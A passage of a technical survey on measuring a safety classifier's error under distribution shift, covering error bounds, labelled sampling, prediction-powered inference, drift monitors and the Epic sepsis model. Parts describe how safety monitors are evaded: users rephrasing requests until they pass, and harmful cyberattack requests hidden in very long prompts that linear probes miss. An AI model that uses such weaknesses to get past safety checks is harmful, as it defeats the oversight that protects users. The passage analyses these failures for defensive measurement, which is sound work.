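Networks trained to make source and target look alike were a predictable exception. Their training removes the differences that let a critic disagree with the network on the target alone, so the critic disagrees little there even if the network is often wrong. For these networks, the bound using logits was at least as high as the true error only 75% of the time.

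Mishra and Liu tightened the bound in 2025. The critic is trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, and these aims conflict on inputs that are common in both domains. The resulting critic often disagrees with h more than any likely labelling rule would. Their method, ODD, trains another classifier to tell source from target and gives little weight to disagreement on target inputs that look like source inputs. It assumes that, where the two domains overlap, h is wrong no more often on the target than on the source.

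In their tests, which added the online comments to the image datasets, ODD reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points for critics that used logits. The share of bounds that were high enough fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. The bounds that failed were too low by only about three points on average, but the 6.6% failure rate is more than six times the 1% that the formula allows. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. They also show that λ returns to the bound if the labelling rule differs between source and target, so if the company rewrote its safety policy in July, its bound would again include a term that it cannot measure.

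### When the better model does worse

The evidence for all these methods comes from particular datasets, and several studies have examined other settings. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions that reverse the positive correlation between source and target accuracy. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label, randomly changed training labels with a probability of 0.5, and trained more than 400 networks. The correlation was negative among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. It was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fitted all the noise.

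This can happen because a network has to rely on details that have nothing to do with the task to fit a wrong label. Suppose that a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 irrelevant features, and that a typical correct answer scores 1 above the boundary. On source data, the contributions of these features mostly cancel. If a shift moves each feature by 0.2 in the unfavourable direction, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, and the answer becomes wrong. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version, in which the probability of an error approaches 1 as the number of such features grows. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because the same noise rate in a larger set means more wrong labels to fit.

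Random changes with a probability of 0.5 are extreme, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The study shows that the correlation can reverse under identifiable conditions, but not that this is common. Still, reviewers disagree about borderline requests, and large networks can memorise their disagreements.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks show a neat line because they contain no shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the source but cannot be relied on elsewhere, such as grass in photographs of cows. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation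 Learning*, had shown that benchmarks in which the correlation reverses do not have a strong positive line. If this is right, a thousand models on a line are evidence only about shifts that leave shortcuts intact, whereas the company should expect shifts that break them. If dangerous requests in spring shared some jargon and the classifier learned to look for it, users who want an answer will drop the jargon.

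Even on the standard benchmarks, an average over the whole target set can hide examples on which better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches for such examples. A search like this will always find a few by chance, but they found subsets whose examples had something meaningful in common and which sometimes made up more than half of the target set. According to MIT LIDS's *Why its critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to avoid confusing spurious correlations with mere difficulty.

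Most of a dataset can show the opposite of the overall trend. Suppose that one model is right on 70% of every part of the target, and that a second model with better source accuracy is right on 66% of one part and 90% of the rest. If the first part makes up 60% of the target, the second model's overall accuracy is 75.6%, which is higher than the first model's 70% even though the second model does worse on most of the data.

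### Larger models

The experiments on these estimators mainly used image classifiers, along with a few small language models such as DistilBERT. Mishra and Liu leave large language models to future work. Sandoval and Topcu's probe-based estimates come closer to the company's situation, but they too require the target to meet a condition.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that model size alone does not remove the problem, although neither tests a label-free estimator. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on questions in which a spurious clue leads to the wrong answer. As the share of such questions in training rose, both models improved on new kinds of misleading clue but got worse on ordinary questions, whereas the line predicts that the two accuracies rise and fall together.

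*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines reward models, which score other models' answers, a job much like a safety classifier's. The reward models in the study were meant to judge answers about images, but they learned shortcuts from the text alone. These shortcuts worked well on test data that resembled the training data and poorly elsewhere, so a developer who looked only at the familiar data would have had little reason to correct them. A training method designed to discourage the shortcuts raised average accuracy on six shifted tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

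### From past shifts to the next one

Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that anyone who relies on an estimator because it worked in earlier experiments is assuming that whatever made it work will also hold for the next shift. They mention Hume's problem of induction but do not pursue it, because the older estimators were not consistently accurate even on past shifts.

They ran one experiment that bears directly on the question. They adjusted each of the older estimators so that its predictions were high enough at a chosen rate on all the datasets but one, then applied it to the remaining dataset. There, the rate at which predictions were high enough came fairly close to the chosen rate but did not reach it. A company that sets a safety margin from past shifts should expect a similar shortfall, for roughly the same reason, which is that the next dataset is not a random draw from the earlier ones.

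The percentages in the results for the critic's bound correspond to 90 predictions, none of which failed when the critic used features. If the 90 were independent, and the next shift came from the same population, the probability of a failure would be below 3.3% with 95% confidence. But they came from only 11 datasets, with several training methods applied to each. If the datasets are the independent units, the limit rises to 24%. Even this limit is optimistic, because four of the datasets were built from ImageNet and so are not fully independent.

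The kind of shifts tested matters more than the number. The benchmarks consist of photographs, tissue slides and similar data, and nobody who produced the target data was trying to fool the classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg rely on this when they argue that the true labelling is never the worst case. The argument is fairly convincing for a satellite image classifier applied to pictures from a later year. For the weapons classifier, it applies to the chemistry students who arrive in autumn but not to users who keep rephrasing a request until it gets through.

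Even among ordinary users, these methods are too imprecise to detect failures on rare events. If dangerous requests make up 0.1% of autumn traffic, missing all of them may lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the smallest average error in the comparison of ALine-D and ATC (0.27 points).

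## The view that the error must be measured on labelled deployment data

The methods described so far use no labels from the target. Many statisticians and safety engineers would tell the company to pay reviewers to label a random sample of autumn traffic instead. The impossibility proofs rely on pairs of labellings that produce identical data when the autumn traffic is unlabelled. Labels from autumn can distinguish these labellings without any assumption about how autumn relates to spring.

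Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call the usual assumptions about shift unverifiable and often unrealistic. They give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither covariate shift nor label shift necessarily holds. Han and colleagues advise developers to state what they assume about the shift, check whether the available data determine the quantity they need under those assumptions, and collect target labels if not.

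### A bound from a random sample

Suppose reviewers label n autumn pairs drawn at random, and the classifier is right on all of them. If its target error were p, the probability of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If the target error p is 3/n or more, the probability of seeing no mistakes in n labelled examples is below 5%, because e^(−3) is 0.0498. A sample with no mistakes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the target error is at most about 3/n. This bound is 1% for a sample of 300 and one in 10,000 for a sample of 30,000. One mistake in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a bound of one in 10,000 would then require 47,000 labels.

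When a classifier's error rate is higher, far fewer labels are enough for a useful estimate. If reviewers find 180 mistakes in 2,000 autumn pairs, the measured error is 9%, with a 95% upper limit of about 10%. The classical bound in the running example was 27%, and it included a joint error that the company could not measure.

This calculation doesn't use the source distribution, the density ratio or the hypothesis class. But the company has to draw the pairs at random from all its traffic, label them correctly, and avoid using them to choose or adjust the classifier.

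### Very low failure rates

Very strong claims are impractical to verify. By the same formula, showing that the error rate is below one in a billion would take three billion labelled pairs with no classifier errors. If a reviewer needs a minute for each pair, 30,000 labels take 500 hours, which is feasible for a company, but three billion take 50 million hours, or about 25,000 people working for a year.

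Engineers met this problem long before anyone used classifiers to guard chat models. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester could conclude from a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

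Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. An observer who wants even odds of another billion clean hours must first watch a billion. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million clean hours must more or less believe before testing that the system will run that long.

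The formula also applies when we count pairs instead of hours. After 30,000 labelled pairs without a mistake, the classifier has an even chance of getting through another 30,000 without one. If the chat model handles 10 million pairs a day, 30,000 pairs is about four minutes of traffic. At that volume, an error bound of one in 10,000 would also permit up to 1,000 mistakes a day.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such tests would take. If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the average would be 114 years. Testing a classifier avoids part of this problem, because a computer can rerun it on millions of stored conversations overnight. But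 Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, and for a safety classifier this is the slow and expensive part.

Littlewood and Strigini add that tests predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and work out how reliable it would be in another. They were describing the problem of domain shift for ordinary software, 17 years before the impossibility theorems.

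The company faces this difficulty even at rates far higher than one in a billion. If dangerous requests make up 0.1% of autumn traffic, a random sample of 30,000 pairs contains about 30 of them. Even if the classifier catches all 30, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 dangerous requests, all of them caught, which means labelling about 300,000 randomly sampled pairs.

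### Getting more from each label

The company can reduce the cost of measuring the overall error by using a second model to check the classifier. Suppose a large language model checks the classifier's output on 100,000 autumn pairs and marks 8% of the outputs as wrong. If the company reported 8% as the classifier's error, the margin for sampling error would be less than 0.2 percentage points, but that margin would not account for the checking model's own mistakes.

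Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct such estimates with a small number of true labels. Reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen pairs that the model has also checked. The corrected estimate is

share marked wrong by the model − average of (model's mark − reviewers' mark),

where a mark is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The first term uses the 100,000 pairs and the second uses the 2,000. Suppose that the model overlooks 30 mistakes that the reviewers find, and marks 10 correct verdicts as wrong. The average difference is then (10 − 30)/2,000, or −1%, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

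The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( variance of the difference / 2,000 + variance of the model's marks / 100,000 ),

which comes to 0.64 percentage points. The 2,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 1.25 points, and it would take about 7,700 of them to match the combined method. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate. It does require both sets of pairs to come from the same distribution, and the model must not have been trained on the reviewers' 2,000 labels. If reviewers label pairs from September and the model marks pairs from November, the correction may be wrong.

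The basic method's correction can also be noisier than the reviewers' labels alone, as when the classifier is wrong on only 1% of traffic and the model disagrees with reviewers on 2%. Later versions multiply the model's marks by an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when the marks are unhelpful.

The company can reduce the number of labels it needs further by choosing which pairs to label. In stratified sampling, it divides traffic into groups of known size, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) instead gives each pair its own probability of selection, which is higher where a model is unsure. The estimate starts from the model's marks on all pairs and adds a correction for each pair that reviewers label, divided by that pair's probability of selection. The correction for a pair with a 1-in-90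 chance of selection is therefore multiplied by 90, which keeps the estimate correct on average. In some of the paper's experiments, this method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

Suppose the model has low confidence on 10,000 of the 100,000 pairs, and these contain four-fifths of its disagreements with reviewers. The company uses half of its 2,000 labels on these pairs and the other half on the remaining 90,000.

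| Method, with 2,000 human labels | 95% margin (percentage points) | Human labels needed for the same margin without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.25 | 2,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.64 | 7,700 |
| Active sampling, useful uncertainty scores | 0.47 | 14,000 |
| Active sampling, misleading uncertainty scores | 0.85 | 4,400 |

In the last row, all the disagreements are among pairs the model was confident about, and active sampling does worse than uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns of this problem. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) responds to it by learning a smooth sampling rule that keeps the variance low.

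These savings apply to the average error and largely disappear for rare, confident mistakes. A miss rate of 1% on dangerous requests means one miss per 100,000 pairs of traffic. To rule out a higher rate, the company has to label traffic the model doesn't flag. If that is 99% of all traffic, the company needs about 297,000 labels there with no misses, instead of 300,000. The margins in the table also rely on a normal approximation, which can fail for the same reason. If one in 2,000 confident verdicts is wrong, a sample of 1,000 labels will include none of these mistakes about 61% of the time, and the calculated margin will not reflect them.

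Some methods get still more out of unlabelled data by bringing back an assumption. In *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026) test for a change using a model's predictions on unlabelled inputs, and report gains even when the predictions are poor. But the test is valid only under label shift or under a fixed input distribution, depending on the question. A company that cannot defend either condition is better off with the random sample.

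### How many labels does each class need?

Han and colleagues work out how many target labels are needed for their prediction sets to contain the true label at a required rate of 90% within every class. The average rate can be high even when the rate for one class is very low. In one of their tests, which used photographs of objects and a classifier calibrated on clip art, the sets contained the true label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time in the worst class.

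The impossibility proof, applied to the running example, shows the problem with having no target labels. Region A is the 5% of autumn traffic that is encoded, and region B is familiar traffic. Dangerous requests in region B make up 0.1% of all traffic.

1. On one possible target, no encoded request is dangerous. On the other, every encoded request is dangerous. The inputs and the spring data are the same in both cases.
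2. On the second target, 98% of dangerous requests are encoded. A rule that includes "dangerous" for at least 90% of dangerous requests must therefore include it for about 90% of the encoded ones.
3. The rule has the same information on the first target, so it behaves the same way there. It adds "dangerous" to about 4.5% of all traffic, and every one of these additions is needless.

To choose between such targets, Han and colleagues label a sample from the target and calibrate each class separately. For each class they sort the labelled examples by how badly the true label fits, and place the cutoff high enough that it is very unlikely to exclude more than 10% of the class. With too few examples, no finite cutoff is safe, so the method includes that label in every set. The guarantee still holds, but the label's presence then provides no information. With K classes and 95% confidence in all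 of them together, a class needs m examples, where

0.9^m ≤ 0.05 / (2K).

This gives 74 labels per class for 60 classes, and 42 per class for the company's two. But if dangerous pairs are 0.1% of traffic, the company would need about 42,000 randomly chosen pairs to find 42 dangerous ones.

The sets can still be large at this minimum. On recordings of new people performing 60 human actions, 79 labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration, which offers no joint guarantee, on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, the sets were 2.25 times as large. If each cutoff must be within ε of its ideal value, the total number of labels grows as K log K / ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate, even with unlimited source data and unlabelled target inputs.

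Rare classes increase the number of labels needed. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, some ten times as common as others. They drew labels at random, using a total that would have given every class a finite cutoff if each had received the right number. On average, 59% of the classes still had no finite cutoff.

### When the traffic changes again

A measurement in October describes October. Let T be the distribution of inputs and labels when the company took its sample, and T′ the distribution later. The classifier h is wrong on a certain set of input-label pairs, and its error is the probability of that set. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any set, so the error can rise by no more than that:

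ErrT′(h) ≤ ErrT(h) + TV(T, T′).

The bound is tight. If requests that the classifier gets wrong replace 5% of traffic that it handled correctly, both the distance and the error rise by five percentage points. A company that found no errors in 2,000 labelled requests from October could bound its error at 0.15% for that month, but only at 5.15% after such a change.

The distance covers labels as well as inputs. A new safety policy that changes the right label for 5% of pairs moves the distribution by 5%, even if users type the same things as before. Unlabelled traffic can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small. Anyone who uses October's measurement to make a claim about December is again making an assumption about shift, though over two months instead of six.

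When harms are rare, a tiny shift in the distribution can greatly increase the classifier's miss rate. If dangerous requests make up 0.1% of traffic, replacing all of them with versions that the classifier misses moves the distribution by just 0.1%, but the miss rate can go from 0 to 100%. Users who share a new phrasing could cause this in a day.

Frequent sampling shortens the gap between measurement and use but requires more reviewing. Establishing a new error bound of one in 10,000 every week takes 500 hours of reviewing, or about 13 full-time reviewers, provided they find no mistakes by the classifier.

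No sampling schedule protects the first users after a change. If labels take two weeks to arrive, the classifier will judge 140 million pairs in the meantime. The company could start with a small group of users and have reviewers check each response before it goes out. This would protect those users, but the measured error would apply to everyone else only if they behave like the first group.

### When the labels are wrong

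The calculations above assume that reviewers label every pair correctly. If they mislabel a share η of the pairs, the classifier's rate of disagreement with them can differ from its true error by as much as η. With η at 1%, a sample of 30,000 pairs with no disagreements supports a bound of about 1.01% instead of 0.01%, and more labels of the same quality will not lower the bound below 1%.

The most important mistakes may not be counted as errors in labelled deployment data. A reviewer without training in chemistry may label a dangerous synthesis route as harmless, and a classifier trained on labels from such reviewers will probably do the same. Because the two labels agree, the measured error on that route is zero. In the running example, the sample correctly measures the target error, which is defined by the labels that reviewers would give. But a safety argument is about actual danger,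 so reviewers' labels matter only as far as they reflect it.

Using a model to label the sample makes the need for labelled deployment data harder to see. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most systems that use a language model as a judge either treat its answers as the truth or apply rough corrections, although such judges make systematic errors. It proposes building the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. This requires knowing those rates, which may have changed on new traffic.

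*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges using model-made labels as ground truth in one of its tests. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement with "ground truth" was agreement with a model. All the systems in the study also came from one model family, so the judge and the systems it judged may have shared blind spots.

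*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a stronger model can work out the right labels from a weaker labeller's attempts when some unobserved factor becomes more or less common. It analyses two common approaches, training the strong model on the weak labels and asking the strong model to improve them. Under the paper's assumptions, both leave an error that does not disappear with more data. A third procedure recovers the right answer in theory, but the paper describes it as idealised and perhaps impractical. Prediction-powered inference does not solve the problem either, because it corrects the model towards the reviewers' labels even when those are wrong.

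### Monitoring as labels arrive

A company can at least find out sooner that its last error measurement is out of date. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that updates with every new label and raises an alarm only when the error has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The monitor allows labels to arrive late or in batches, and to cover only some of the traffic.

1. Before deployment, compute an upper limit U on the source error from held-out source labels.
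2. As target labels arrive, keep updating a lower limit L on the average target error so far.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

In step 2, Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold simultaneously at all times. An ordinary limit is valid for only a single look at the data, so checking it after every label creates many chances for a false alarm. In their simulation, the false-alarm rate of this approach soon exceeded the intended 10%. With the simultaneous limits, a false alarm can occur only if U or L is wrong, so if the average error never exceeds the source error by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. This holds for any kind of shift, even if the target keeps drifting, but the labelled examples must be independent.

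The monitor does not raise an alarm for harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not how long a real problem can go undetected, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the error is low. For a safety argument, the company would also need an upper limit on the target error. The same kind of statistics can provide one, but this takes as many labels as before.

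Averaging over the whole period causes further delay. Suppose the error is 4% for 30 days and then jumps to 14%, and the tolerance is five points. The running average takes another 30 days to reach 9%, and the alarm comes later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. With one step a day and δ at 0.1%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

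Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this monitor with prediction-powered inference. Their version receives one true label and 15 model-generated labels at each step, and it keeps the same kind of guarantee on false alarms however bad the model-generated labels are. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error exceeded the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version using only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test with a language model answering questions, the average error exceeded the permitted level at step 280, and the first two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively.

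Those experiments involved large rises in the overall error. A monitor with a tolerance of one percentage point might never react if the classifier started to miss every dangerous request, because such requests are so rare. The company could monitor the miss rate instead, but a random sample of 1,000 labelled pairs a day would contain only about one dangerous request.

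## Do labelling rules and coverage hold in practice?

Researchers who have labels from deployment can measure a classifier's error and also check, after the fact, whether the labelling rule stayed fixed and whether the source covered the target. Both are factual questions, and much of the disagreement between the views comes from different expectations about the answers.

If the labelling rule stays fixed and no input becomes more than B times as common, the target error is at most B times the source error. So if the error rises by a factor of k, either the rule changed or some inputs became at least k times as common. Telling which happened requires comparing source and target labels on similar inputs. A stable error rate doesn't prove either assumption, because new mistakes on unfamiliar inputs can offset a fall in the share of difficult familiar ones.

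### Splitting a fall in accuracy into its causes

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a rise in error between changed inputs and changed labelling. Two labelling rules can only be compared on inputs that occur in both domains, so the method uses a shared distribution, which gives each input x a probability proportional to S(x)T(x)/(S(x) + T(x)). Write e_S(x) and e_T(x) for the probability that h mislabels x under the source's rule and under the target's. The rise in error is the sum of three differences:

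1. the average of e_S over shared inputs minus its average over source inputs, which is due to changed inputs;
2. the average of e_T minus the average of e_S, both over shared inputs, which is due to changed labelling;
3. the average of e_T over target inputs minus its average over shared inputs, which is again due to changed inputs.

Suppose chemistry questions rise from 20% of the company's traffic to 80%. In spring the classifier errs on 10% of chemistry questions and 2% of everything else, and a new policy then raises its error on chemistry questions to 15%. The overall error rises from 3.6% to 12.4%, or 8.8 percentage points. The shared distribution gives chemistry and everything else equal weight. Moving from spring traffic to the shared distribution adds 2.4 points, changing the policy adds 2.5, and moving from the shared distribution to the later traffic adds 3.9. The new policy therefore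 accounts for 28% of the rise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tabular data, in which each row describes a person or an event. They found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, changed labelling accounted for more than half of the fall. The table gives some of their examples.

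| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
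| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last shift themselves by changing the proportions of two age groups within one state. Accuracy fell by 11 points, even though the labelling rule stayed fixed and coverage by age was good, with neither group becoming more than four times as common.

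In these results, "labelling" means the relation between the label and the columns in the table, which can change because a column is missing. The model for Puerto Rico had no information about how well people spoke English. When Liu and colleagues added it, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. This supports the earlier point that recording more about each case makes a fixed labelling rule more plausible, though it usually makes coverage worse.

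The 87.2% figure is a poor guide to how often labelling rules change in general, because the researchers selected pairs with large falls in accuracy. They also trained a model on the largest demographic group in each of five standard benchmarks and tested it on the smallest. It did nearly as well as a model trained on the smallest group, which suggests that the labelling rule carried over. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the loss of performance across 15 tasks correlated closely with changes in the proportions of the labels. Changes in either the rule or the inputs could explain this pattern, since both can alter those proportions.

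Liu and colleagues expect changes in labelling to matter less for images and text, because the input itself usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. That seems right for the company's reviewers, who read the whole prompt and response. But the company's decision to rewrite the policy in July can still change which label the same prompt and response should get.

### Changes in how inputs are recorded

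The labelling rule can also appear to change when only the recording of the data has changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. They simulated a fault in the step that attaches listening records to users, so that a random half of users appeared to have no activity. The users behaved as before, but "no activity" no longer always meant that a user hadn't listened.

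The effect can be large. Suppose that 10% of users are really inactive and 60% of these leave, while 10% of active users leave. After the fault, 55% of users appear inactive, and the labelling rule for that recorded value changes from a 60% chance of leaving to about 19%, although nothing about the users has changed.

Importance weighting makes this worse, because it treats the apparently inactive users like the inactive users of the past. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. When users really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. After the simulated fault, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A different method, which assumes that outcomes stay the same while the recorded features change, was off by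 0.05 after the fault but by 0.41 after the real change in behaviour.

A company that monitors only the recorded inputs cannot tell these cases apart. The same thing could happen to the weapons classifier if a software update cut off long conversations before they reached it. The classifier could then receive identical text from two conversations that reviewers, who see the full text, label differently.

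### Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a maker of medical-record software, supplies hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63.

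The two evaluations used different labels as well as different patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63, which people often cite as a model failing on new patients, therefore combines the effects of a changed labelling rule and changed patients, and these two figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

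A comparison of nine hospitals within one study gives better evidence about the patients. The hospitals' AUROCs, listed in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), range from 0.54 to 0.72. Each hospital supplied at least 33,000 cases, so chance explains very little of the spread. The frequency of sepsis can't explain it alone either, because the AUROC compares one patient from each class and so stays the same under label shift. The patients within each class must therefore have differed in some way between hospitals.

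The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. If so, the labelling rule may have been the same everywhere, and some hospitals had more of the patients on whom the model does badly at any hospital. Researchers would have to compare similar patients across hospitals to check this.

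Epic's second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients, does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another, and the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%. These results show that a threshold chosen in one hospital may have a very different miss rate in another, although the study did not test one fixed classifier, because each system had adjusted the model separately.

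The results also depend on what counts as one example. At Michigan, the second version had an AUROC of 0.82 when Wong and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, and 0.72 when they counted every prediction made during a stay. The model, patients and definition of sepsis were the same in both cases. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published results for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, and many studies of such models count by patient. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from how they count examples rather than from domain shift.

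Another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, shows why a stable average proves little. It predicts which inpatients will need intensive care or die. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 at Epic's own sites, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a study of 500 COVID patients, to 0.85. A hospital that relied on the average could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform there.

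### Can a second classifier tell the inputs apart?

None of the hospital studies measures coverage directly. One way to test it is to train a second classifier to guess whether an input came from the source or the target. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, its accuracy a gives a lower limit on the density-ratio bound:

B ≥ 1 / (2(1 − a)).

Suppose no input is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source. Then every input's source probability is at least 1/B times its target probability, so the two distributions share at least 1/B of their probability. Even the best classifier is wrong on half of this shared part, so its error is at least 1/(2B).

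An accuracy of 99% on held-out inputs therefore means that B is at least 50, and 99.9% means that it is at least 500. In Ben-David and colleagues' 2006 experiment with news articles and biomedical abstracts, the distance of 1.796 corresponds to an accuracy of about 95%, so B was at least about 10.

Low accuracy does not show that B is finite. If 0.1% of autumn traffic is entirely new and the rest is unchanged, B is infinite, but the best possible accuracy is only 50.05%. High accuracy can also be misleading, because the second classifier may have found a difference that does not affect the label, such as a new greeting in every response from the chat model. A person has to look at what separates the two sets.

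Liu and colleagues use such a classifier to find the inputs that their two domains share. With samples of equal size, an input that the classifier assigns to the target with probability π has an estimated target-to-source density ratio of π/(1 − π), so a probability of 0.98 gives a ratio of 49. The company could sort autumn traffic by this ratio and read the conversations with the highest values.

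### Probes and long prompts

Many safety classifiers are now probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model already computes while it processes a text, so running a probe adds very little computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in long prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

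| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

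This is a case of missing coverage. The labelling rule did not change, since a request for an attack is just as harmful with a million tokens of code around it, but the training data contained no prompts that long. The linear probe fails because it averages a score over all tokens, so a 100-token request gets about 0.01% of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt.

The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so its false-alarm rate did not reveal the problem. Its overall error would not have revealed it either if attacks were rare. If 0.1% of long prompts were attacks, that error would have been only about 0.09%.

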